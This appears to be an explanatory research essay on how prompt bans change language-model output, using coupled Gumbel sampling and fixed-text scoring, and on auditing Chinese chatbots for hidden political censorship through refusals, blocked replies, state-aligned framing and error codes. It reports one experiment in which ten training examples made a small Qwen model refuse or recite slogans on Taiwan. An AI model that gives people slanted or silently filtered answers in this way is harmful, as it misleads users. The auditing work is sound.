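The difference in brackets can't exceed 1, so the change can't exceed b. If 5% of baseline answers contain "however", exact conditioning can raise or lower the share with bold titles by at most 5 percentage points. A mask has the same limit because, given the same random draws, it leaves every compliant answer unchanged. If a ban in the prompt cuts the share with bold titles from 80% to 40%, the model must be doing more than avoiding the word.

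The limit is useful only for items that are rare in the baseline. For a comma ban, b is close to 100% because nearly every long answer contains a comma, so exact conditioning could change almost any opening. For a word that would never occur, such as "walrus" in an answer about encryption, the limit is practically zero.

### Free answers also part early

Suppose at some point in an answer the model gives "however" a probability of 0.5, "but" 0.3 and "yet" 0.2. Two independent draws agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they differ 62% of the time even without a constraint. If a mask removes "however", the probabilities of "but" and "yet" rise to 0.6 and 0.4. A free draw and a masked one then agree with probability 0.3 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.26, so they differ 74% of the time. The mask removes a word the model would have drawn half the time, but disagreement rises by only 12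 percentage points.

Over several tokens, chance alone makes most pairs of free answers diverge. Most steps are more predictable than this one, but even if two draws agreed 80% of the time at each step, two free answers would still be identical after ten tokens in only 11% of cases, and after 20 tokens in 1%. Divergence between free and constrained answers within ten tokens is therefore weak evidence of an effect of the constraint, unless pairs of free answers stay identical for longer.

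Later differences are even harder to interpret. Suppose the free answer begins "However, the plan is slow" and the constrained one begins "But the plan is slow". The constraint acted only on the first word, but the missing comma shifts every later word, so a position-by-position comparison shows differences throughout. The new word may also lead to a different sentence and then a different topic. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that slight differences in token choice accumulate rapidly.

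### Scoring one text under both prompts

One remedy is to fix the text. The researcher takes a finished answer y and computes the probability of each token twice, once after the free prompt x and once after the constrained prompt x′. The drop at position t is

d_t = log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − log p(y_t | x′, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

Both terms use the same preceding tokens, so an early difference can't carry over to later positions. Rana's measurement of "Paris" with and without a ban is the simplest case, because no answer text comes before the word.

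Suppose a free answer begins "The plan is cheap. However", and that two models, which assign it the same probabilities without a ban, respond differently to one:

| Token | Without a ban | Ban, model A | Ban, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| plan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| cheap | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| However | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

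In model A, "However" accounts for 96% of the total drop, as the competition view predicts. In model B, 40% of the drop comes from the first token, before any contrast appears, which suggests a different kind of answer. Averaged over many free answers, the drops at all positions add up to the KL divergence between the free and constrained output distributions, so the method divides a constraint's total effect among the positions in the text.

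With a mask, the drop at a forbidden token is infinite, so a bounded measure such as total variation distance works better. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of token probabilities. When a mask removes "however", the distance equals the word's original probability, 0.5 in the example. A researcher can plot the distance at each position against the forbidden word's baseline probability there. If a ban in the prompt only competes with the word, the distance should be smaller than under a mask but still rise and fall with that probability. If the model switches to another kind of answer, the distance should be large at the first token, even where "however" had almost no chance of appearing.

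This method can mislead because it makes the constrained model follow a text it might never have written. Once an answer has a bold title and two numbered steps, the model will probably predict a third step, with or without a ban. The drops could then be large at the first token and small afterwards, even if the model's own constrained answers differ throughout. Scoring a constrained answer under both prompts as well would show whether the result depends on the choice of text.

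A related experiment could test how much the opening matters by giving the model the first ten tokens of its unconstrained answer and letting it continue under the ban. If the answer returned to its usual length, the choice of opening would explain much of a response collapse. If the answer were still short, the ban would also have to affect later text.

### Generating both answers with the same luck

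Coupled sampling lets the model write its own answer under each condition but uses the same random numbers for both. This requires a sampler that keeps the random numbers separate from the model's probabilities, which the Gumbel-max trick does. At each step, the software draws a random number u(w) between 0 and 1 for every token w, converts it into noise,

g(w) = −log(−log u(w)),

and picks the token with the largest total log p(w) + g(w). The noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.

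To see why this gives each token the right probability, let e(w) = −log u(w). The total is then log(p(w)/e(w)), so the token with the largest total is the one with the smallest e(w)/p(w). This ratio behaves like a waiting time that exceeds t with a probability of exp(−p(w) · t). The token with the shortest wait wins. The probability that w wins is

∫ p(w) · exp(−p(w) · t) · Π exp(−p(v) · t) dt,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and the product covers all other tokens v. The exponents add up to −t, because the probabilities sum to 1. The expression is therefore p(w) · ∫ exp(−t) dt, which equals p(w).

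The table shows two possible draws for the three-word example. Each cell gives log p(w) + g(w).

| Noise for "however", "but", "yet" | "however" | "but" | "yet" | Free choice | Choice with "however" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, −0.3 | −0.49 | −0.30 | −1.91 | "but" | "but" |
| 1.1, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.41 | −0.80 | −0.41 | "however" | "yet" |

Masking "however" doubles the other two probabilities. This adds the same amount to both totals, so their order stays the same. The masked choice therefore differs from the free one only when "however" would have won, which happens half of the time:

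| Share of draws that differ | Independent draws | Coupled draws |
|---|---|---|
| Two free draws | 62% | 0% |
| A free draw and a masked one | 74% | 50% |

The free model writes "however" half of the time and the masked model never does, so no sampler could bring the last figure below 50% without distorting the probabilities. Over a whole answer, the free and masked texts are identical up to the first "however" in the free text. A prompt restriction can also change the probabilities of other words. But if it only lowered the probability of "however" to 0.1 and kept the ratio of "but" to "yet", coupled draws would differ 40% of the time, and only when the free model chose "however".

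The result depends on the sampler. A common alternative lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number falls. Free and masked draws that use the same random number differ 70% of the time when the tokens are ordered "however", "but", "yet", but 50% of the time when they are ordered "but", "however", "yet". Ravfogel and colleagues object to this method because its results depend on this arbitrary order.

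The Gumbel-max trick avoids the problem through a property called counterfactual stability. A draw can switch from one token to another only if the second has become more probable relative to the first. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the sampler picked A and a change then raises A's probability to 0.7, the sampler must pick A again when it uses the same noise.

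Starting both runs with the same random seed is often enough to couple them. Chatzi and colleagues note that this fails when one run resumes from the middle of an earlier answer, because the random numbers no longer line up with the tokens, so they store the state of the random number generator at every step. They add that cutting off improbable tokens, as nucleus sampling does, can break counterfactual stability. Rounding on a busy server can make even two unconstrained runs diverge, so the first check should be to couple the baseline with itself and count how often the texts differ.

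### Small changes spread through the text

Coupled sampling, which reuses the original random numbers when regenerating text, shows how far an apparently minor change can spread. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about a Captain Lyra who searches for the Golden Isle, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The wording changed after a few tokens with new random numbers, but with the original ones, the next sentence and the start of the one after it stayed the same before the stories diverged. The new name shifted the model's probabilities enough to change the ending from a captain who has lost everyone she loved to one who reunites with a lost sailor.

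They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 ordinary prompts, using two models. At every temperature and cut-off they tried, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the old random numbers than when they drew new ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues extend the method to texts for which nobody recorded the random numbers. They work backwards from the text. If the model wrote "but", the total for "but" must have been the largest, so the software draws a value for that total and then a lower one for every other token. Subtracting the log probabilities leaves noise that could have produced the text. In the three-word example, masking "however" would never change an observed "but". It would change an observed "however" to "but" 60% of the time and to "yet" 40% of the time. Many noise values fit the same text, so a researcher should draw several sets. With this method,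 researchers could couple constrained answers to a baseline collected months earlier, if the same model is still available.

They used the method to look for side effects of changes inside a model. One technique, MEMIT, edits a single fact, and they used it on GPT2-XL to move the Louvre to Rome or the koala's habitat to New Zealand. They then generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens from the openings of random Wikipedia sentences, which should be unrelated to either edit. An unedited model would reproduce every text exactly from the recovered noise. After an edit, the edit distance from the original, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other, was 10% to 15%, the smallest effect of any technique they tested.

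Training Llama 3 to follow instructions changed much more. In one example, the original model continued a biography by describing the man as a weightlifter, and the tuned model made him a squash player. The MEMIT edit also didn't reliably change the fact it targeted. In 75 texts that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, about 55% of the regenerated versions mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Unrelated details also changed.

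None of these experiments tested a banned word, but they show why coupled sampling doesn't replace a matched control. If a captain's name can change the end of a story, an irrelevant sentence in the prompt probably can too. To attribute an early difference to a ban, a researcher should generate three answers from the same random numbers: one unconstrained, one with the ban, and one with an irrelevant instruction of similar length. The ban has an effect beyond that of an irrelevant instruction if its answers diverge from the unconstrained ones sooner or more often than the control answers do.

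### The coupling weakens after the first difference

Coupled sampling reuses the same noise at each position in the text, so the noise is much less useful once the texts are misaligned. After "However," becomes "But", the word "plan" comes one position earlier, where the noise originally helped choose the word before it. Very predictable words will still match, but uncertain ones will differ almost as often as in independent answers. Coupled sampling therefore finds the first difference reliably but is much less informative about later ones.

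Replayed noise can still preserve some similarity over a long text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) recovered noise from students' writing and replayed it while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote each text to earn a different mark. They measured similarity as 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Without further training of the model, replay raised similarity from 0.314 to 0.560 for summaries by school students, and from 0.305 to 0.402 for essays by university students learning English. The rewrites matched the requested mark slightly less well than before. They also scaled the noise to control how closely the rewrite follows the original. Scaling is useful in a writing tool, but a researcher should avoid it because it changes the probabilities of the output.

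Combining the two remedies can locate later changes. The software steps through the free answer with the constrained prompt and the original noise. At each position, it records whether the model would have picked a different token, then continues from the free answer's own token. A mask would change the choice only at each "however". A ban that also affected the model's general style would change choices elsewhere too, and one could plot the frequency of those changes by position.

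### Fewer answers for the same precision

Coupling can also make ordinary comparisons more precise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compare two models that share their random numbers. If R and R′ are the scores of the two answers, then

Var(independent difference) = Var(coupled difference) + 2 · Cov(R, R′),

where the covariance is for coupled answers. If the two answers tend to succeed or fail together, coupling makes the difference less variable without changing its average.

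The same formula applies to a marker. Suppose 40% of free answers and 30% of constrained answers contain a list. With independent answers, the variance of the difference is 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.45. If coupling pairs every constrained answer that contains a list with a free answer that also contains one, the variance falls to 0.09, and the researcher needs a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

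Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a smaller but still useful reduction in the number of samples needed. On multiple-choice computer science questions, they needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with one and three billion parameters to a given accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was practically zero for very different ones. A constraint study compares a model with itself, which should help, but a ban that changes the first token of a long answer may remove most of the benefit. The size of the reduction therefore roughly indicates how early the texts diverge.

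Coupling also changes the results when a judge picks the better of two answers. Suppose a model gives a good answer 50% of the time when free and 40% of the time under a ban, and the judge calls answers of equal quality a tie. With independent answers, the judge prefers the free one in 30% of pairs and the constrained one in 20%. With coupling, these figures fall to 10% and 0% in this simple case, because every good answer under the ban is paired with a good free answer. The gap is 10 percentage points either way, but the independent comparison wrongly suggests that the ban often improves an answer.

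Corvelo Benz and colleagues saw a similar effect when GPT-4o compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed copy. Coupling increased the number of ties by 24%. In a ranking of six models, the two versions tied for first when their answers were independent, but the original alone came first when they were coupled. Preference rates from coupled and independent studies therefore can't be compared directly.

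### Working without the sampler

Both remedies need more than the finished text. Fixed-text scoring requires the probability of every token in an answer the researcher supplies. Coupled sampling requires control over the random numbers, or enough next-token probabilities for the researcher to do the sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that companies could use coupled sampling on their own closed models, but outside researchers can usually use it only on open-weight models. It also requires the two models being compared to share a vocabulary, and a constraint study meets this requirement because both answers come from the same model.

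When only the text is available, the first word is the safest to compare, because no earlier words in the answer can differ. Suppose each answer responds to a different question, and 80 of 100 free answers and 40 of 100 constrained ones begin with a bold title. The z value for this difference is 5.8, far beyond what chance would produce. For later words, one can compare only answers with the same opening, such as "Gradient descent is", so the samples shrink quickly. If 30% of answers share that opening, 100 answers leave only 30 for comparing the fourth word.

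### The first tokens under a ban

The most direct evidence that constraints change the start of an answer comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. For five prompts and two bans, they recorded the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first 20 positions, with and without the ban. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. On their scale, 0 means that the distributions are identical and 1 means that they share no tokens. The table also shows the overlap between the two lists of 50 tokens.

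| Position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.544 (35% overlap) | 0.460 (42%) | 0.512 (36%) |
| 4 to 10 | 0.983 (8%) | 0.873 (13%) | 0.780 (22%) |
| 11 to 20 | 0.995 (9%) | 0.908 (13%) | 0.896 (15%) |

Researchers conclude that, under a constraint, the models commit to a different strategy within the first one to three tokens. In their example, Llama's unconstrained answer on gradient descent opens with a title in bold, while its constrained answer opens with "Gradient descent is a way to find".

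The later rows add little to this conclusion. The comparison appears to follow each answer's own text, so by position 11 it compares the next words of two different sentences. Two free answers that diverged by chance could also produce values near 1. A single extra token at the start, such as the marker for bold text, would misalign otherwise identical answers. The study has no figures comparing two free answers, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the bans.

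Even the first row averages the clean measurement at position 1 with measurements at the next two positions, where the texts may already differ. Llama's average of 0.544 could come from 0.03 at the first token and 0.80 at each of the next two. The gradient descent example suggests that the first token changed in at least some cases. Reporting position 1 separately, for the ban and for an irrelevant instruction, would show how typical that example is.

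If the early change is real, it is evidence that these bans don't act only where the forbidden item would appear, since neither a bold title nor its plain replacement needs a comma. It fits a switch of strategy well. But under a comma ban, exact conditioning could also favour openings that lead to short answers, and the limit based on b can't rule this out. The same measurement with a ban on a rare word would be much more informative. A ban on opening pleasantries would be less informative because it applies to the first words themselves.

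The position of the ban in the prompt may matter too. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues put it after the question, so it was the last instruction before the answer. To test whether this made the opening more sensitive, one could move the same sentence before the question and measure the first token again. If a prompt contains several constraints, their order should vary between runs; otherwise, one that always comes last might appear stronger only because of its position.

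### Violations late in a long answer

A constraint's influence might also fade as the answer gets longer and the text moves further from the instruction. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-following on math problems with a benchmark called MathIF. It reports that models trained to reason at length often follow instructions less well, especially when they generate longer outputs. Simple interventions partly restored compliance but made the reasoning worse.

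A longer text is more likely to contain a banned word, even if the probability at each token stays the same, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the ban becomes less effective as the answer goes on. To show that it does, a researcher would need to find more violations per 1,000 tokens late in the answer than early on.

Recording only the first violation in each answer can hide a rise in the violation rate. Suppose half of the prompts have a violation rate of 0.4% per token and the other half 0.1%, both constant throughout the answer. The average rate at the start is 0.25%. After 500 tokens, most of the answers without a violation come from the second group, and the average rate among them is only about 0.15%, so the ban appears to grow stronger even though neither group's rate has changed. Counting every violation avoids this problem but introduces another, because a banned word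 that has appeared once may be more likely to appear again.

The baseline rate can also vary with position. A model may use "however" mostly in the last third of an answer, where it discusses objections, so late violations could reflect higher semantic pressure there. A fair comparison therefore uses the same part of free and constrained answers. For example, "however" might appear 1 time per 1,000 tokens early in free answers and 4 times late, and a ban might cut these rates to 0.25 and 1. Violations would then be four times as frequent late in the answer, even though the ban removed 75% of uses in both parts.

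## Can a hidden filter be inferred from the output?

The tests described so far compare a model's text under a constraint with the same model's text without it. People who use a company's chatbot usually can't make this comparison, because only the company can switch its filters off. They need a substitute for the unfiltered text, such as answers on other topics or from other models, and every substitute also differs from the filtered answers for reasons other than the filter.

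Political censorship in Chinese language models is the best-documented case, and a restriction should exist because the law requires one. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that prohibit content such as "inciting separatism" and tell companies to prevent illegal content by screening for it and retraining their models. A government report on a 2025 enforcement campaign mentions both training and filters. The company BaiChuan changed how it collects data, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content. Because companies use both methods, an outside observer wants to know which answers the restriction changes, and whether the change comes from the model itself or a separate filter.

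### Reasoning as a baseline

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this reasoning as a substitute baseline. They used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics, each covered by at least one article that Chinese authorities had suppressed. They also asked it to comment on 20 topics they expected to be harmless, such as global warming and the assassination of Shinzo Abe.

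R1's service gave no answer on 12 of the sensitive topics. Four requests returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank reply. For the other topics, the researchers computed a relevance score:

relevance = 100 · (topic keywords in the answer) / (topic keywords in the reasoning).

If the reasoning contains four of a topic's keywords and the answer contains one, the score is 25. On 72 sensitive topics the score was zero, so the answer contained none of the keywords although the reasoning did. No baseline topic scored zero. (The paper gives the 72 topics as 11.1% of the non-empty replies, but they are 11.1% of all 646 topics. Of the 634 topics with a reply, they are 11.4%.)

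The reasoning is an attractive baseline because it comes from the same model, prompt and run as the answer, but it has a different purpose. A model often begins its reasoning by restating the request, which puts the keywords there, while an answer can discuss the topic in other words. If the topic is "hospital closures", an answer about clinics shutting down contains none of the keywords. Qiu and colleagues define this kind of censorship as an off-topic answer without the keywords, but they counted the 72 cases by keywords alone. They report that most of these cases concern criticism of the government or calls for collective action, so paraphrase probably doesn't explain all of them.

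The score can also miss censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, answered that Taiwan has always been part of China. This answer repeats "Taiwan" and "independence", so a keyword count would rate it as relevant.

Twenty baseline topics are too few to show that answers without keywords are unusual. Even if such answers were as common for harmless topics as for sensitive ones (11.1%), a sample of 20 would contain none about 9% of the time. The full range of scores gives stronger evidence. Sensitive topics scored lower than baseline topics, with a p-value of 0.001 for specific events and 0.029 for general issues.

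However, the baseline prompts differed in wording as well as topic. The sensitive prompts asked about a "social issue in China", while the baseline prompts asked only about a "social issue". Mentioning China could have changed the answers even on a harmless topic. Asking R1 about global warming both in China and in general would measure this effect.

### An expected answer from another model

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have written without interference. They gave each piece of R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, and treated V3's reply as the "expected" answer. They then scored how similar the vocabulary of V3's and R1's answers was, from 0 to 1.

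The similarity measure weights each word by its frequency in the answer and by

log(N / (1 + n)),

where N is the number of texts, here two, and n is how many of them contain the word. As printed, this formula gives a word that occurs in only one answer a weight of log(2/2), which is zero. The score would then ignore exactly the words that R1 had left out. Common software uses a modified formula without this problem, so the researchers may not have run the printed version.

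Qiu and colleagues listed the words that appeared in the expected answer but not in the actual one. On general issues, the most frequent missing words were "review" or "comment" (114 cases), "dimension" (91) and "objective" (87). On specific events, the list also included "suggestion" (83), "improve" (59), "fact" (58) and "transparency" (52). They conclude that R1 suppresses evaluation, analysis and references to accountability.

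Many of these words are also used to review drafts. V3 received the reasoning as its prompt, so it may sometimes have assessed the reasoning instead of answering the question, for example by praising the text as objective, listing its dimensions and suggesting improvements. "Transparency" is harder to explain this way. Listing the missing words for the 20 baseline topics would show which ones come from the procedure.

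The researchers also found that some words, such as "innovation" and "influence", were more frequent in R1's actual answers. They suggest that these words may reflect propaganda because they are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. But "influence" is an ordinary word, and R1 used it more than expected on general issues and less than expected on specific events.

V3 is also a poor baseline because it has restrictions of its own. Naseh and colleagues tested it on 10,030 English prompts that R1 had refused or answered with stock phrases, and V3 did the same on 13.4% of them. If both models avoid a subject, the expected and actual answers will look alike and the comparison will miss the restriction. This may have happened with historical topics, where the expected and actual answers were consistently similar even though about a quarter of the topics showed censorship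 by the earlier counts. Environmental topics showed the opposite pattern, with no blocked or keyword-free answers but significantly lower similarity than the baseline.

### One answer per topic

Qiu and colleagues do not report asking about any topic more than once. They used a temperature of 1.3, so a second run might have produced a different set of 72 topics.

If R1 had an 11% chance of omitting the keywords on each sensitive topic, a single run would produce about 72 answers without them. It would produce the same number if R1 always omitted the keywords on 72 particular topics and never on the others. Collecting ten answers per topic would distinguish these cases. If the omissions were random, hardly any topic would have five or more answers without the keywords, whereas if they depended on the topic, 72 topics would have no keywords in any of their ten answers.

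Repeating the requests would also help to interpret the eight blank replies. A server that fails at random on 1.2% of requests would leave about eight of 646 topics blank, and would have a 78% chance of leaving none of the 20 baseline topics blank. If the same eight topics came back blank in every run, a random fault would be very unlikely.

Repeated sampling can't replace the missing baseline. It can show that R1 consistently avoids a word on a given topic, but an unrestricted model might avoid it just as consistently.

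### Models from China and elsewhere

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with a baseline of five models from the United States. They asked the models 145 questions about Chinese politics in random order, in 100 conversations per model where possible. The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, cases from human rights reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that it had blocked.

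When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, and on average they stayed shorter after refusals were excluded.

The difference in accuracy was less consistent. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she was a journalist and had been arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses failed this test, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only 8.3% of the time, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's low figure may be misleading because the model refused so often. If the 8.3% refers to all questions, it amounts to about 21% of the questions the model answered. Errors included describing the imprisoned Nobel laureate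 Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

Chinese models might differ for reasons other than regulation. They may have learned from different text, or their developers may have had different customers and fewer resources. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in two ways:

If censored Chinese text in the training data caused the refusals, a model should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. However, a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers, so the difference between languages probably understates the effect of the training data.

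Thirty of the questions concerned less sensitive subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, such as regulations and top leaders. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which is evidence against a general difference in ability or caution. It is weaker evidence against the influence of training data, because censorship removes text mainly on sensitive subjects. A model trained on little text about Liu Xiaobo may invent a biography for him, but a lack of training text doesn't easily explain why a model would decline 60% of the questions.

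Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor in the refusals, but they do not claim to have shown that it causes them. Regulation could act through the training data, later training or a filter, so even proof that it causes the refusals would not show which of these produces them.

### Changing only the place

All these models are now out of date, and the best comparison of newer ones uses a closer substitute for the baseline. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government differed, so the topic, length and task stayed practically the same.

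Four Chinese models (Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek and Doubao) refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the fictional place. For example, Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to give one for Chinese cities. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to sampling variation, and the results for the fictional place show that the models do not react to place names in general.

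The four American models also refused more often when the request concerned China (22.9%, compared with 0% for the foreign democracy). Part of the effect plausibly comes from caution about the risks to people who organise politically in China. More frequent refusals about China therefore aren't enough to identify a Chinese restriction, although the effect was much larger in the Chinese models.

The gap between places was 42 percentage points smaller when the researchers asked the Chinese models in Chinese than when they asked in English. One reason is that in Chinese the models more often avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by referring the user to official channels. Such deflections made up 23.0% of political answers in Chinese and 2.2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English.

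### From refusal to reframing

A restriction can also produce a fluent answer that follows the government's account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for such answers in nine open-weight models that accept images. They call it state-aligned framing when an answer advances the official narrative, such as describing tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade". Each model described politically sensitive images or commented on named subjects, with three runs per prompt. The results for four successive models from Alibaba were:

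| Model | Refused | State-aligned framing | Median length without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Counting only refusals would make the newer models look less restricted. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the answers with state-aligned framing. Short answers distinguished the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, but they would also be a misleading marker here because the models with the most state-aligned framing wrote the longest answers.

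The increase in framing may be partly an effect of length, since a longer answer has more opportunities to include an official phrase. Comparing the framing rate per 1,000 characters would show how much of the increase remains after accounting for length. The models also differ in size and design. Framing is also hard to judge. Three human experts agreed only moderately, and the main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found 44% of the cases that at least two of them had identified.

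Prompts in Chinese increased state-aligned framing in every model. In the two models from outside China, it rose from 1.6% to 6.4%, and their training text is a likely explanation. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in Kimi K2 Thinking, which matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

### Signs of a separate filter

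The clearest sign of an external filter is an action that the model can't perform by writing text. Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Ernie Bot's website suggest a new topic and then erase the conversation from the user's history. The model could have written the suggestion, but other software must have deleted the conversation. An error code that shows that the content caused the error is similarly strong evidence.

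In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found such codes when they tested current models. They asked the models for social media posts based on 50 harmless political claims and 50 factual claims critical of China, each worded four ways. The table shows how often the Chinese models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
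| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |

Kimi's provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China-critical claims with an error code. These blocks can explain only part of Kimi's 64-point drop. Even if the model would have complied with all 55, its compliance rate would have risen from 24% to about 52%, still 36 points below its rate for harmless claims. The rest of the drop must come from the model's training, a hidden instruction or a filter that leaves no error code. DeepSeek V4 Flash had an even larger drop without any blocks. Not every Chinese developer's model has this restriction in English, as GLM 5.2 shows.

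Audits that count blocks together with the model's own refusals lose the distinction between them. Liu and colleagues, for instance, counted an inspection error from Qwen's service as a refusal. They note that their experiments can't separate restrictions in the model from restrictions on the server.

Another of their tests rules out a filter that blocks any incoming text on these subjects. They gave DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi the same political requests in Chinese but asked only how much collective action each request involved. The models classified the requests without refusing, which such a filter would have prevented. A filter on the models' answers could still explain the earlier refusals, because a short label contains little for it to block.

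### Signs of training

The strongest evidence that training causes a restriction is that it persists when someone runs the published model without the company's server. Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still restricts its answers in this case. All 10,030 restricted answers they collected had an empty reasoning section, followed by a stock statement in favour of the Chinese government in 97.3% of them and an explicit refusal in the other 2.7%.

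Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found reasoning that contained at least one keyword in every reply that wasn't blank or an error. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of the service. Comparing reasoning with answers can't reveal a restriction that also empties the reasoning, so an auditor should record missing reasoning as a separate marker.

A little training can make a model give stock refusals that look like the work of a filter. Naseh and colleagues added ten questions about Taiwan, each answered with the same refusal sentence, to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The trained model restricted 98.5% of its answers to new questions about Taiwan. When they used stock political statements instead of refusals, the figure was 82%.

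The table sets out the likeliest source of each pattern and the main alternatives.

| Pattern | Likeliest source | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Error code that names the content | External filter | Few, if the message is accurate |
| Blank reply | External filter | Server fault, or a model that stops at once |
| Text that breaks off or disappears | External filter | Length limit or lost connection |
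| Stock refusal or slogan | Training | Filter that inserts a prepared reply |
| Vague answer or missing facts | Training | Hidden instruction, or little training text on the subject |
| Fluent official account | Training | Hidden instruction |

A filter that works by rejection sampling cannot be detected from any single answer. Over many answers, it makes certain facts or words rarer, but training the model to avoid them would do the same, and so could a hidden instruction to be cautious about politics.

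For an open-weight model, researchers can compare the company's service with their own copy, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama. A restriction that appears in both is in the model, while one that appears only in the service could come from an added filter, an added instruction or a different version of the model, and the comparison doesn't show which. Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models. If a closed model gives vague answers without error codes or deleted text, they can measure how its answers differ between topics, places and languages, but they can't tell whether a separate filter is involved.
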